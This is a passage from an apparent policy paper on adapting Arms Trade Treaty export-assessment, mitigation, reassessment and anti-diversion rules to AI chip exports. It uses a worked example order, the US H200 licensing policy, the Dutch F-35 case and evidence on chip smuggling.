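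A "more likely than not" test permits the order, since 3% is far below 50%. It would still permit the order if the harm were a hundred times as great. A test of expected harm multiplies the chance by the size of the harm, which gives 0.03 × $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is nearly four times the $0.4 billion in benefits, so the official refuses. The break-even chance is $0.4 billion divided by $50 billion, or 0.8%, and the official refuses at any higher chance.

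Now suppose the cloud company accepts measures that cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm falls to $0.25 billion and the official can approve the order. If the measures also reduced the benefits to $0.3 billion, for instance because the company gave up some paying customers, the official could still approve it. The table keeps the benefits at $0.4 billion and varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Result of the expected-harm test |
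|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3% | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Refuse |
| After risk-reducing measures | 0.5% | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | Approve |
| Chance only a quarter of the original estimate | 0.75% | $50 billion | $0.375 billion | Approve |
| Harm only a fifth of the original estimate | 3% | $10 billion | $0.3 billion | Approve |
| Remote chance of a global catastrophe | 0.01% | $5 trillion | $0.5 billion | Refuse |

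An official could dispute every one of these numbers, and the probability is the least well supported. The chain of guesses in the previous section put it at 0.6%, just under the break-even point, but the plausible range extended far above and below that point.

The size of the harm depends on moral choices as well as facts. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, $50 billion corresponds to 5,000 deaths. Putting a price on 5,000 people held without trial is much harder, and many lawyers would object to trying, because human rights law does not let a government buy the right to detain people arbitrarily.

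The benefits are no easier to measure. At two dollars per chip-hour, 10,000 chips running constantly would earn $400 million in about 27 months, but rental income only shows what customers pay. A hospital may gain far more than its bill, and an advertising firm's gain may be partly its competitor's loss. The benefits also seldom go to the people who would be harmed. A strict reader of the treaty would leave out most of these benefits anyway, since cheaper computing for local firms does little for peace and security.

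The last row of the table also shows that even a tiny chance of an imagined catastrophe can outweigh any benefit if the catastrophe is large enough. With AI, such catastrophes are easy to imagine. If officials had to count every one, they would use numbers that nobody could check to refuse nearly every large order.

Calculations like this still help officials find the assumption that decides a case. In the example, officials who agree on the harm and the benefits need only decide whether the chance is above or below 0.8%. They can look for evidence of that instead of arguing over whether 3% is "substantial".

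### Counting only the risk the export adds

The test should count only the part of the example's 3% that *this order* adds, because the exporter cannot affect the rest. Suppose the developer already rents 20,000 chips elsewhere and will probably train the same model anyway. If the chance of the attack is 2.8% without the order and 3% with it, the order adds 0.2 percentage points, or $0.1 billion of expected harm, and passes the test. If the developer has few other chips and the chance without the order is 1%, the order adds two percentage points, or $1 billion of expected harm, and fails the test.

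The High Court reasoned similarly about Israel's operations in Gaza. It held that the exception for F-35 parts had not created the grave risk to life there and that suspending their supply would not remove it. But a state can cause harm by adding to an existing danger, so the parts may still have added to the risk.

Any exporter can use the same logic to excuse a sale, by claiming that a rival would fill the order anyway. If all exporters reason this way, none will refuse. The International Court of Justice rejected a related defence in the Bosnia case of 2007, in a ruling the High Court quotes at length. A state cannot escape its duty to prevent genocide by proving that its own efforts would have failed, the ICJ held, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

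A chip treaty could have the official subtract the danger posed by chips that the end user already has or can demonstrably obtain, but assume that other parties to the treaty will refuse the same order. That assumption is reasonable for advanced chips because a few countries control most of the steps in making them. It would be unrealistic if a large producer stayed outside the treaty, and the parties would then have to decide whether to accept losing some sales to keep a common rule.

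Benefits need the same treatment. If the universities in the example could rent equally good capacity from another company at the same price, the order would benefit them little, however valuable their research is.

### Three drafts for chips

The three drafts below are proposals for a treaty on chips. None lets a state offset a listed harm with commercial gains or its own security interests. They differ on when a state must refuse an export.

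#### A likelihood threshold

> A party shall not authorise an export of AI chips if, after considering mitigating measures, it finds that an identified end user would more likely than not use the chips to commit or facilitate a listed harm.

This is the Swiss reading with the added requirement of an identified end user. It would block exports to the interior ministry that plans to extend its detention system to two more provinces.

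A 50% threshold doesn't account for how bad the harm would be. It permits both a 40% chance of one unlawful arrest and a 40% chance of a nerve-gas attack. Hardly any order from a commercial cloud company would reach 50%. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because a threshold of 2% would catch the example order but also block chips for any police force with a few violent officers. A buyer could also get around a low threshold by splitting a risky order into ten smaller ones, each with about a tenth of the risk.

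The draft's defenders can answer that officials would at least apply it consistently. Governments could not stretch its meaning to block a rival's trade, exporters could predict the result, and the parties could deal with catastrophic risks in a separate AI treaty, which Article 6(2) would then enforce. That is a good answer if such a treaty exists, but without one the draft would allow the chip orders that worry people most.

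#### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

> A party shall not authorise an export of AI chips if specific evidence indicates that, after mitigating measures, the export would raise the chance of a listed harm by more than (a) 20 percentage points, for a serious violation that does not fall under (b) or (c); (b) one percentage point, for a harm that could kill more than 1,000 people or cause comparable damage; or (c) 0.1 percentage points, for a harm that could kill more than 100,000 people. The party shall add related orders together.

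With the invented numbers, the example order falls under (b). It fails if it adds three percentage points to the risk, but passes if measures cut that increase to half a point. The ministry's order fails under (a) because the chips would make detentions in the two new provinces much more likely.

Officials cannot reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, least of all for a model that nobody has yet trained. Under the draft, they could therefore present a guess as a measurement, and a determined government could choose the guess that supports the decision it wants. Insurers and safety regulators can work with small probabilities because they usually have records of past accidents, but few comparable records exist for AI.

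The requirement of specific evidence answers part of this. To refuse an order, an official would need facts about the end user, such as its work for a weapons programme or the theft of its earlier models, and not just an imagined catastrophe. The percentages would then determine how strong a case officials need, with a weaker case being enough for a disaster than for a limited harm. In some cases experts' estimates would still differ by a factor of ten, and for those the draft does little more than require officials to write their estimate down where others can criticise it.

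Another objection is that the draft leaves out benefits, so one slightly risky customer could deprive a country's hospitals of chips. But the cloud company can usually drop that customer and keep serving the hospitals, whereas it is harder to exclude one recipient from the F-35 pool.

#### Presumptions by buyer and size

> A party shall presume approval of an order if the buyer's total for the year is below 50 million TPP, the buyer knows who its customers are, and no party or UN body has issued a reasoned warning about any of them. It shall presume refusal if (a) a military, police or intelligence body that a UN body has found responsible for serious violations would use the chips, directly or through a contractor, or (b) resellers that do not disclose their customers would control more than a tenth of the capacity. If both presumptions apply, refusal prevails. Specific evidence may rebut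 either presumption.

Fifty million TPP is about 3,200 H100s. An official could apply most of this draft from documents, without estimating probabilities. The draft also removes the reward for ignorance that weakened the harm assessment proposed in the previous section. In the example order, resellers control 15% of the capacity, so the official would presume refusal until the resellers agreed to disclose their customers or the company cut their share to 10%.

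However, categories are a poor substitute for judgement. A new company with a clean record may be a front for a weapons laboratory, while a police force with a history of abuses may have reformed and want the chips to find missing children. Buyers would also learn the categories and arrange their orders to avoid refusal. A government could misuse warnings by issuing them against a competing exporter's customers.

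Since evidence can overturn either presumption, a wrong category wastes time and effort but does not decide the case. The treaty could also provide that a warning only removes the presumption of approval, so that no state could block another's exports merely by issuing a warning. Basing the presumptions on conduct and disclosure would fit better with the Arms Trade Treaty's ban on discrimination than Scher and colleagues' approach, which bases them on whether the buyer's state is a party.

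Officials cannot use presumptions to decide the orders in the middle, which are large, come from buyers with no bad record and include one or two doubtful customers. The parties would need a threshold for these orders, and the falling threshold suits them better than "more likely than not", under which officials would approve almost all of them. Officials would then have to estimate small probabilities only for these orders, where the effort is justified.

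The example order would go through both stages. Once the resellers agreed to disclose their customers, there would be no presumption either way, because the order is more than three times the size limit for presumed approval. The official would then turn to the developer and refuse the order because, on the invented figures, it would add three percentage points of risk. To win approval, the cloud company would have to show that it could reduce the added risk to one point or less.

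## Reducing the risk, and reviewing the decision after delivery

An exporting state may still approve a chip order that carries too much risk if safeguards can make it safer. Article 7(2) of the Arms Trade Treaty requires the state to consider whether measures could mitigate the risks it has identified, but does not require it to adopt any. Under Article 7(3), the state decides after considering "available" measures, so an official should not count a safeguard that the buyer has refused or that nobody knows how to carry out.

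### What counts as a mitigating measure

Governments use the term loosely. When the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation discussed it in 2023, some delegations named steps in their own licensing procedures, such as consulting embassies and intelligence services, asking for a detailed description of the intended use, or requiring the consent of every authority concerned. Such steps give officials more information about a danger but don't reduce it. If an embassy learns that a police force beats its prisoners, for example, reporting this to the licensing officials does not stop the beatings.

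Other measures are meant to change the buyer's behaviour. A United Nations toolkit suggests that the importing state declare how it will use the weapons and promise not to use them for anything else. It also suggests joint programmes to help that state comply with humanitarian and human rights law. Delegations mentioned training soldiers in the effects of their weapons, managing stockpiles better and reforming the security forces. Some states also require exporters to run internal compliance programmes, which can include human rights checks.

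In practice, states use few measures aimed at the harms in Article 7. Vestner's survey, which the working group quotes, found that only a few states' end-user certificates prohibit certain violations of humanitarian and human rights law. States rarely pay for training or reform because they lack the money. Officials interviewed by the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, were sceptical about mitigation in general. They treated a recipient's own policies against gender-based violence as useful information about the recipient, but hardly as mitigation.

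The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts mitigating measures if they are "timely, robust and reliable", and if both sides can carry them out and do so in good faith. A buyer's assurance does not replace the exporter's own assessment, and the exporter should compare the assurance with the buyer's past conduct.

Training usually fails the requirement to be timely, because a state must decide on an export on a particular day, while a course in the law of armed conflict may take years to change how an army behaves, if it ever does. Suppose an official approves the 5,000 rifles from the first section because the police force will start a human rights course next spring. If the rifles arrive in the autumn, the police will have them for months before the first lesson. Delegations told the working group that they deal with this by monitoring results and reacting to changes after the export,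 but the exporting state can do little once the police have the rifles.

### Conditions on a data centre

An exporting state can attach conditions to a data centre that apply from when the operator switches the chips on until it scraps them. The operator runs the site continuously and keeps records of who used it, so a safeguard can operate during the use it is meant to control. This removes much of the timing problem, but the safeguard may still not work.

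Screening tenants, the customers who rent computing power, mainly reduces the risk from known abusers such as weapons laboratories and security services. The operator establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for, and an auditor can check the answers against company registers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical ways of controlling computing power and rates such checks as feasible in the near term. The main weakness of screening is that a customer can split its work among several operators, so that each sees only a modest client, and the operators would have to share information to notice the split.

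Reports on very large training runs address the risk that someone trains a model beyond an agreed limit. The operator can estimate a run's size without reading the customer's code, because it already records chip-hours, chip types and network traffic for billing. Ansari rates this monitoring as deployable now. A customer that stays below the threshold proposed earlier for large-scale remote access, 26 billion TPP-hours a year, can perform at most about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on 8-bit numbers. That is close to 10²⁵, the level above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An operator that reported every customer above the threshold would therefore catch almost all training runs above that level on its own chips.

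The reports would have to be fast. The AI developer in the example order would pass the threshold after 27 days, and a quarterly report might reach the exporting state after the developer had finished training. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for operators to set warnings at fractions of a limit. A warning at half the threshold would come after about two weeks.

Heavy use is also weak evidence of training, because running a finished model for millions of people can take just as many chips. Researchers have built programs that recognise training from power and network data with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters are even less useful, because a training run the size of the open model BLOOM's would barely show on the building's meter. BLOOM's training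 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while the 10,000 chips in the example order would use up to 168,000 a day.

Security standards reduce the risk that someone steals a model's weights and passes them to people no official has assessed. Specialists can check compliance by trying to break in. A dishonest employee may still copy the weights, and the standards are pointless if the developer publishes the weights.

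Access for auditors makes it harder to fake compliance with the other conditions, though it does not directly reduce any of these risks. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the operator's bills account for 65 million, an auditor can ask what the chips did for the other 22.6 million. Some chips will have been idle or broken, and the operator's maintenance logs should match that explanation. The check fails if the operator falsifies both sets of records or its government keeps the auditors out. Inspecting the building and confirming where the chips are fall mostly under the Article 11 duty to prevent diversion.

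Volume caps limit how much harm a buyer can do at once, and they are the easiest condition to check because the exporter can count its own shipments. They do not restrict how the buyer uses the chips it is allowed to buy, and the buyer may find a second supplier.

Delivery in stages makes later shipments depend on how the buyer used the earlier ones, which the exporting state can judge from audits and the operator's reports. A buyer could behave well until the last shipment arrives and then give anyone it likes access to the chips. This risk is lower for chips than for rifles, because a cloud company will want newer chips within a few years, while a police force may keep its rifles for decades.

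### The American conditions on H200 chips

In January 2026, the United States introduced conditional approval for some AI chips exported to China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the processing speed of an H100 and faster memory, qualifies for case-by-case review. The presumption of refusal remains for Chinese companies' data centres in most other countries.

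Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American buyers. The combined processing performance of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the same product received by American customers. This cap does not depend on how the Chinese buyers behave. If American customers had received a million H200s, the cap would be 500,000.

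An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The test stops a manufacturer from passing off a faster chip as a permitted one, but it does not show how anyone will use the chip.

The conditions on customers are closer to the mitigation measures Article 7(2) describes. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that users of these kinds will not get remote access. It must describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and list the intended remote users located in, or ultimately controlled from, any of eight countries, including China, Iran and Russia. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's authorisation to give model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name.

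The restriction on weights is valuable because it still applies to the model after training, when the chips matter less, but it is very hard to check. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the buyer's computers are in China, where the rule does not require anyone to admit auditors. The Bureau has committed to routinely confirming the exporter's certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but much of the information comes from the buyer. The required security description covers the building, although a thief would more likely take the weights over a network. By the Red Cross test, the customer conditions are relevant to misuse but not very reliable. The volume cap and the laboratory tests are robust, but they have little to do with misuse.

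Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, justified the policy in a Bureau announcement by predicting that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That aim differs from reducing harm to people abroad, which may explain why the conditions only partly fit Article 7.

Deliveries started slowly. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Kessler telling Congress in July that "very few" had shipped so far. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

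The January policy still appears to be in force, since Morrison Foerster does not list it among the main provisions rescinded by the Bureau's rule of November 2026. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping under it. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, the same number as in the example order.

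The trade is too recent to show whether buyers kept to the conditions, but there is some evidence about how the Bureau approved the sales. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, based on unnamed sources, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals and sometimes to grant them over other departments' objections. If the report is right, the American procedure lacked the consent of all the authorities concerned, a safeguard that some parties to the Arms Trade Treaty count as mitigation.

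### The Dutch licence for F-35 parts

If a safeguard fails after the export, Article 7(7) applies. It encourages an exporting state that learns of new relevant information to reassess the authorisation, after consulting the importing state if appropriate. A long case in the Netherlands tested whether states have a duty to reassess.

The Netherlands has a warehouse for parts of the F-35, the combat aircraft at issue in the British case described earlier. In 2016, the Dutch minister for foreign trade issued a general licence for exporting them. Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders explain in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* that this licence, NL009, runs indefinitely and covers deliveries to Israel without a separate licence for each. Officials therefore did not have to reassess any delivery, although the licence allowed its use to be halted for foreign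 policy or security reasons.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's response in Gaza, the minister reassessed the licence and let the exports continue. The organisations Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum went to court in November. They lost in December, but on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled for them. It found a clear risk that Israel would use F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law and ordered the state to stop supplying the parts. The minister then amended the licence to exclude parts whose final destination was Israel, and the state appealed.

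In the meantime, the defence ministry wanted diplomats to look for ways to supply the parts from other countries, according to *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), an article on Joop, an opinion site that relays reporting by the broadcaster NOS.

In the Supreme Court, the state argued that it had reassessed the licence voluntarily and had never been obliged to do so. The Procurator General, who advises the court independently, disagreed. He relied on the purpose of the Arms Trade Treaty and on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect for" those conventions. In his view, the state had to reassess the licence if new information showed a clear risk of serious violations.

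The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) held on 3 October 2025 that the minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does reassess one must apply the mandatory criteria of the treaty and of the EU's arms export rules. If the minister finds a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law, the licence can no longer be used for those goods, and according to Pijnenburg and colleagues no other considerations can change that. British ministers had weighed such considerations when they exempted F-35 parts from their own suspension. But the Dutch judges could apply the criteria directly because a Dutch decree makes the treaty's obligations part of national law, something Britain has not done.

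The court also found that the Court of Appeal should not have assessed the risk itself. Decisions on security and foreign policy depend on political judgements and sometimes on secret information, so the judges sent the question back to the minister, who had six weeks to answer it. The export ban stayed in place during that time.

The government told parliament on 6 October that exports were unlikely to resume. PAX, one of the claimants, says in its statement *Crucial victory* that the government later completed the reassessment and kept the ban because it still saw a clear risk. PAX also says that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since 12 February 2024.

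Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for relying on the wording of Article 7(7) and the drafting history while giving much less weight to the treaty's purpose. The judgment also does not explicitly consider Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, though the rules on interpreting treaties call for taking other relevant international law into account. These are good reasons to think that a state may have a duty to reassess under the Geneva Conventions, but weaker reasons to read that duty into Article 7(7) itself. The drafters wrote "shall" in the six paragraphs before it and "encouraged" in this one, and treating "encouraged" as "shall" ignores that choice.

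### Whether to make reassessment compulsory

The Dutch ruling gives ministers a legal reason to leave files closed. A minister who reopens a file must apply the clear-risk criterion and may have to stop a profitable or politically useful trade, but the treaty imposes no such duty if the file stays closed.

The problem is limited for ordinary arms sales. If every delivery needs its own licence, Article 7 already obliges the state to assess each one as a new export. The problem is greatest for general licences and for goods that have already arrived. AI chips would often fall into the second group, since a cloud company can install 10,000 of them within months, and most of the evidence about how customers use them comes only after that. If a chip treaty left reassessment optional, it would require states to assess exports only before delivery, when they have the least evidence.

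A compulsory rule would have drawbacks. A duty to reopen the file after every newspaper story would overwhelm licensing offices. Governments could also use reviews to put pressure on a customer in an unrelated dispute. AsiaOne reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused President Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Governments could use the threat of a licence review in the same way.

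A size limit and a requirement for specific information would avoid most of the workload. Political misuse is harder to prevent, but a government can already use voluntary reassessment to threaten a customer. A duty that set the same criteria for every review would at least make it easier to see when a government had some other motive.

The trigger in Article 7(7) would also need changing. It encourages a state to reassess an authorization when the state "becomes aware" of new information. If reassessment became mandatory under that wording, states would have a reason to avoid becoming aware. A fixed yearly review would remove that incentive because it would happen whether or not the licensing office had received new information. Officials would review the operator's reports and the auditors' findings.

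Even when reassessment is compulsory, the official who approved the export has to be judged on the information available at the time. A bad outcome does not by itself make the original approval unlawful. Otherwise, officials would have a strong reason to conclude in every review that nothing had changed.

### What an exporter can still withhold

A reassessment achieves little unless the exporting state can act on it, and the state cannot easily get chips back after delivery. At the congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why Commerce Department guidance let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips that they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called this unacceptable, but neither of them described a way to take the chips away.

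The exporter's best remaining way to influence the buyer is to withhold the next delivery. This works well against a cloud company that plans to grow, because it will lose customers to competitors that can buy newer chips. It has little effect on a ministry that already has all the chips it wants.

Control over repairs gives some influence over chips already in service. Meta reported that faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example order would have about 900 such faults a year. Many need only a restart, but without replacements the operator would have fewer working chips each year or have to buy spares on the black market. Withholding software support also works gradually, because the programs already on the machines keep running, though without security fixes or improvements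 for new kinds of models.

These measures are slow, and the operator decides which customers bear the losses. It may keep the dangerous customer and drop the universities. Before withholding anything from the whole site, an exporting state should therefore ask the operator to close the dangerous customer's account. At two dollars per chip-hour, losing the developer's business on 2,500 chips would cost the cloud company in the example order about $3.7 million a month until it found other customers. Closing the entire site would cost it nearly $15 million a month and hurt every other tenant.

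Some proposals would let the exporter switch chips off remotely. Ansari describes one design in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip track a "usage allowance" that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. If a hostile owner ignores warnings and does not need repairs for years, this may be the only measure that would quickly end their use of the chips.

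But the technology for a built-in off switch is not ready. Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An off switch would also be a target for attackers. Anyone who stole the means of using it could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, which is the kind of cyberattack an export assessment is supposed to prevent. Buyers would have to trust the exporting state's current and future governments. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. A real switch would give every buyer a reason to look for another supplier. A chip treaty should not require an off switch, since an operator that cooperates can close an account without one.

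Even if there is no off switch, buyers need to know what could make them lose their supplies. A company that borrows several hundred million dollars to build a data centre has to repay the loan over years, and its lenders will charge more, or refuse, if a foreign official can change the terms at any time. The November 2026 rule allows existing services 90 days, which is a short time to replace a major tenant. Clear grounds for suspension and a chance to correct the problem would make the risk easier to price, and would make it harder for a government to present a commercial quarrel as a safety review.

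### Draft clauses and the example order

No treaty in force contains the following clauses, which are a proposal:

> (1) A party may rely on a mitigating measure only if the buyer has accepted it in writing, it will take effect before the use it addresses, and someone independent of the buyer can check it.
>
> (2) An authorisation for more than 50 million TPP shall require the operator, from the day the chips enter service, to (a) identify every customer that uses more than 2.6 billion TPP-hours a year, including resellers' customers; (b) report within seven days any customer whose use over twelve months passes 13 billion TPP-hours; (c) meet the parties' agreed standards for protecting model weights; and (d) open its customer and billing records to independent auditors.
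>
> (3) The party shall divide the delivery into at least two stages and assess each stage as a new export.
>
> (4) The party shall reassess the authorisation every year until five years after the last delivery, and within 60 days of receiving specific information that an end user is causing or preparing a listed harm. It shall apply the criteria for a new export to the facts at the time of the reassessment.
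>
> (5) If the export no longer meets those criteria, the party shall require the operator to end the dangerous use within 14 days. If the operator does not comply, the party shall suspend further deliveries, replacement parts and technical support for the facility until it does.

The identification threshold in paragraph 2 equals about 19 H100s running all year, so it leaves out small customers. The reporting threshold is half the level proposed for large-scale remote access. Paragraph 3 closes part of the gap in the Dutch case, because a general licence could no longer cover all of a large order.

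In the previous section, the official refused the example order because the developer would add three percentage points to the risk of a serious cyberattack, and the limit was one. Suppose the three points are the product of a 30% chance that the developer trains a dangerous model, a 50% chance that a hostile user obtains it, and a 20% chance that this user carries out the attack. The cloud company offers strict security for the weights, which would halve the second figure. The developer promises to test its models and delete dangerous ones, which might halve the first. Together, both measures would cut the added risk to 0.75 points, and the order would pass.

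Under paragraph 1, the official could count the security measures, because independent specialists can test them before the developer moves in. But no outsider could confirm that the developer had kept no copy of a dangerous model, and its parent company might instruct it to keep one, so the official could not count the promise to delete such a model. The security measures alone leave the added risk at 1.5 points, which is still too high.

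The official could instead approve a first stage of 7,500 chips on condition that the developer gets no access to them, and refuse the other 2,500 for now. The local firms and universities would get their capacity, and so would the resellers once they had disclosed their customers. The billing records would show whether the company had complied. After a year, the company could apply for the other 2,500 chips with an audited record, and perhaps with a different customer.

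The clauses would not catch everything in time. If a front company for the developer passed the resellers' checks and rented all 1,500 of their chips, it would reach the reporting threshold after 23 days, and the report could take another seven. Even if the exporting state acted on the day the report arrived, the operator would have 14 more days to close the account. In those 44 days, with the chips running at half their full speed, the front company could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, not much less than DeepSeek used to train V3, and it would keep the resulting model. Checking a customer's identity before it rents any chips therefore matters more than any later review.

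## Article 11: keeping chips from unauthorised users

The conditions proposed in the previous section work only if the chips stay in the approved data centre and the cloud company knows who rents them. Otherwise the exporting state may supply a user it never assessed. Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty deals with this danger, which it calls diversion.

### Duties and encouragements

Paragraph 1 of Article 11 obliges every state party "involved in the transfer" to take measures to prevent diversion. It therefore binds the importing state and any state the weapons pass through, whereas the duty to assess exports in Article 7 binds only the exporting state. Paragraph 2 obliges the exporting state to assess the risk of diversion and consider mitigating measures. The other steps it lists, such as examining the parties, asking for certificates or refusing the export, are optional.

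Paragraph 3 requires the exporting, importing and transit states to cooperate and exchange information, but only "where appropriate and feasible" and as their national laws allow. Paragraph 4 requires a state that detects a diversion to take appropriate measures, which may include warning other affected states, examining the diverted shipment and investigating.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 encourage but do not require states to share information about corruption, trafficking routes and illicit brokers, and to report through the treaty's secretariat on what they have done about diversion. A state that knows a broker's history but has no part in the current sale therefore has no duty to warn the exporter.

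The duty to prevent diversion requires effort, not a guaranteed result. A state that examined the buyer, obtained assurances and checked the delivery has complied even if thieves steal the weapons a year later. The International Court of Justice interpreted the duty to prevent genocide similarly in the Bosnia case, holding that states must use all means reasonably available to them but need not succeed.

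Article 11 also has no equivalent of Article 7(3), so it does not itself forbid a sale, however high the risk of diversion. In *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2020 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the arms control researcher Brian Wood notes that the Article 7 and Article 11 assessments often overlap and that states may carry them out together. For example, if the likely recipient of diverted rifles is a terrorist group, an official can refuse the export under Article 7.

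Article 11 covers only the weapons in Article 2(1). According to Wood, many states wanted it to cover ammunition and parts too, at least for small arms, because these are cheap, portable and easy to hide. AI chips are expensive but also portable. A server with eight H100s fits in a van and, at about $30,000 per chip, holds $240,000 worth of processors.

Two other articles support the duty. Article 8 requires importing states to take measures to ensure that exporters get relevant information on request, which may include documents about the end user. Article 12 requires exporting states to keep records of their authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years, longer than most AI chips stay in service. The article also suggests recording quantities, models and end users, but does not mention serial numbers.

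### How much states do about diversion

The parties have supplemented Article 11 with voluntary guidance. The treaty secretariat's list of this guidance, *Tools and Guidelines*, includes a July 2018 set of possible measures and a September 2021 paper on assessing diversion risk. In August 2023 the parties added practical steps for post-shipment controls, in which an exporter checks, with the importer's cooperation, that delivered weapons are still where they should be.

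In 2020 the parties also created the Diversion Information Exchange Forum, where member and signatory states can discuss specific cases of suspected or detected diversion. It first met formally in August 2022. Its meetings are closed so that governments can discuss ongoing investigations, but this means outsiders cannot tell how many cases it has helped to solve.

The little published evidence on how much states use these tools suggests that practice varies widely. At the March 2026 meeting of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, the European Union's representative listed post-shipment checks among the EU's recommended practices. Chile reported that its own checks were limited and that it relied on diplomacy and end users' assurances. Germany and Switzerland are among the few European states that send officials to inspect exported weapons on site. Wood also found that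 exporters do not always check whether a delivery has reached the stated end user. This is partly because of cost, since a state that sells rifles to 40 countries would need many inspectors, and partly because exporters are reluctant to offend customers.

A chip treaty could do better here, since a large order of chips goes to one or a few buildings. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers in a hall that an inspector can walk through in an afternoon, whereas the same number of rifles may be spread over hundreds of police stations.

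### Three meanings of diversion

The treaty comes closest to defining diversion in its preamble, which refers to diversion "to the illicit market, or for unauthorized end use and end users". Wood adds dictionary definitions and one from research on prescription medicines, in which diversion means rerouting or misappropriating a medicine so that it reaches someone other than the intended patient. This last definition suits chips because it depends on who the intended user was.

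Applied to chips, diversion could mean relocation, a change of control, or unauthorised remote use.

*Relocation* means that the hardware goes somewhere other than the intended data centre, either in transit or after delivery. All of Article 11 fits this case. The exporter can assess the risk in advance, transit states can inspect cargo, and any state that finds the chips can seize them and warn the other states.

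In a *change of control*, the hardware stays in place but passes to someone else, for example when a company from a restricted state buys the cloud company. Wood explains that an arms transfer normally involves both physical movement and a change in ownership or control, which need not happen at the same time. The preamble's reference to unauthorised end users covers the new owner if the authorisation named the old one. The exporter can ask, as arms exporters often do, for a promise not to pass the goods on without consent. The importing state can watch its company register, but transit states can do nothing because no cargo moves.

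*Unauthorised remote use* occurs when the cloud company keeps the chips but gives remote access to a customer the exporting state did not approve. This fits the preamble's words "unauthorized end use", but not the ordinary meaning of diversion, in which the buyer gives up possession. Examining the parties and demanding assurances, both in paragraph 2, would help. Paragraph 4 also suggests examining diverted shipments, which would not help here because no shipment has been diverted.

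Remote use also raises a problem that arms exporters rarely face. A customer is unauthorised only if the export licence limits who may use the chips. If the licence for the example order named only the cloud company and its address, the company could rent all 10,000 chips to the AI developer without diverting anything. A chip treaty would therefore have to regulate the terms of licences as well as breaches of them.

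### The scale of smuggling

SemiAnalysis estimates, as noted earlier, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is about 2.1 million H100s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million of the newer B200s at their maximum of 1,000 watts each. The true number would be lower if the estimate includes the power for cooling and the rest of the servers. The figure is a rough guide because nobody can count a hidden trade directly.

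Court cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, or half the example order, in about seven months.

Nvidia, the main manufacturer, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

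### Checks before delivery

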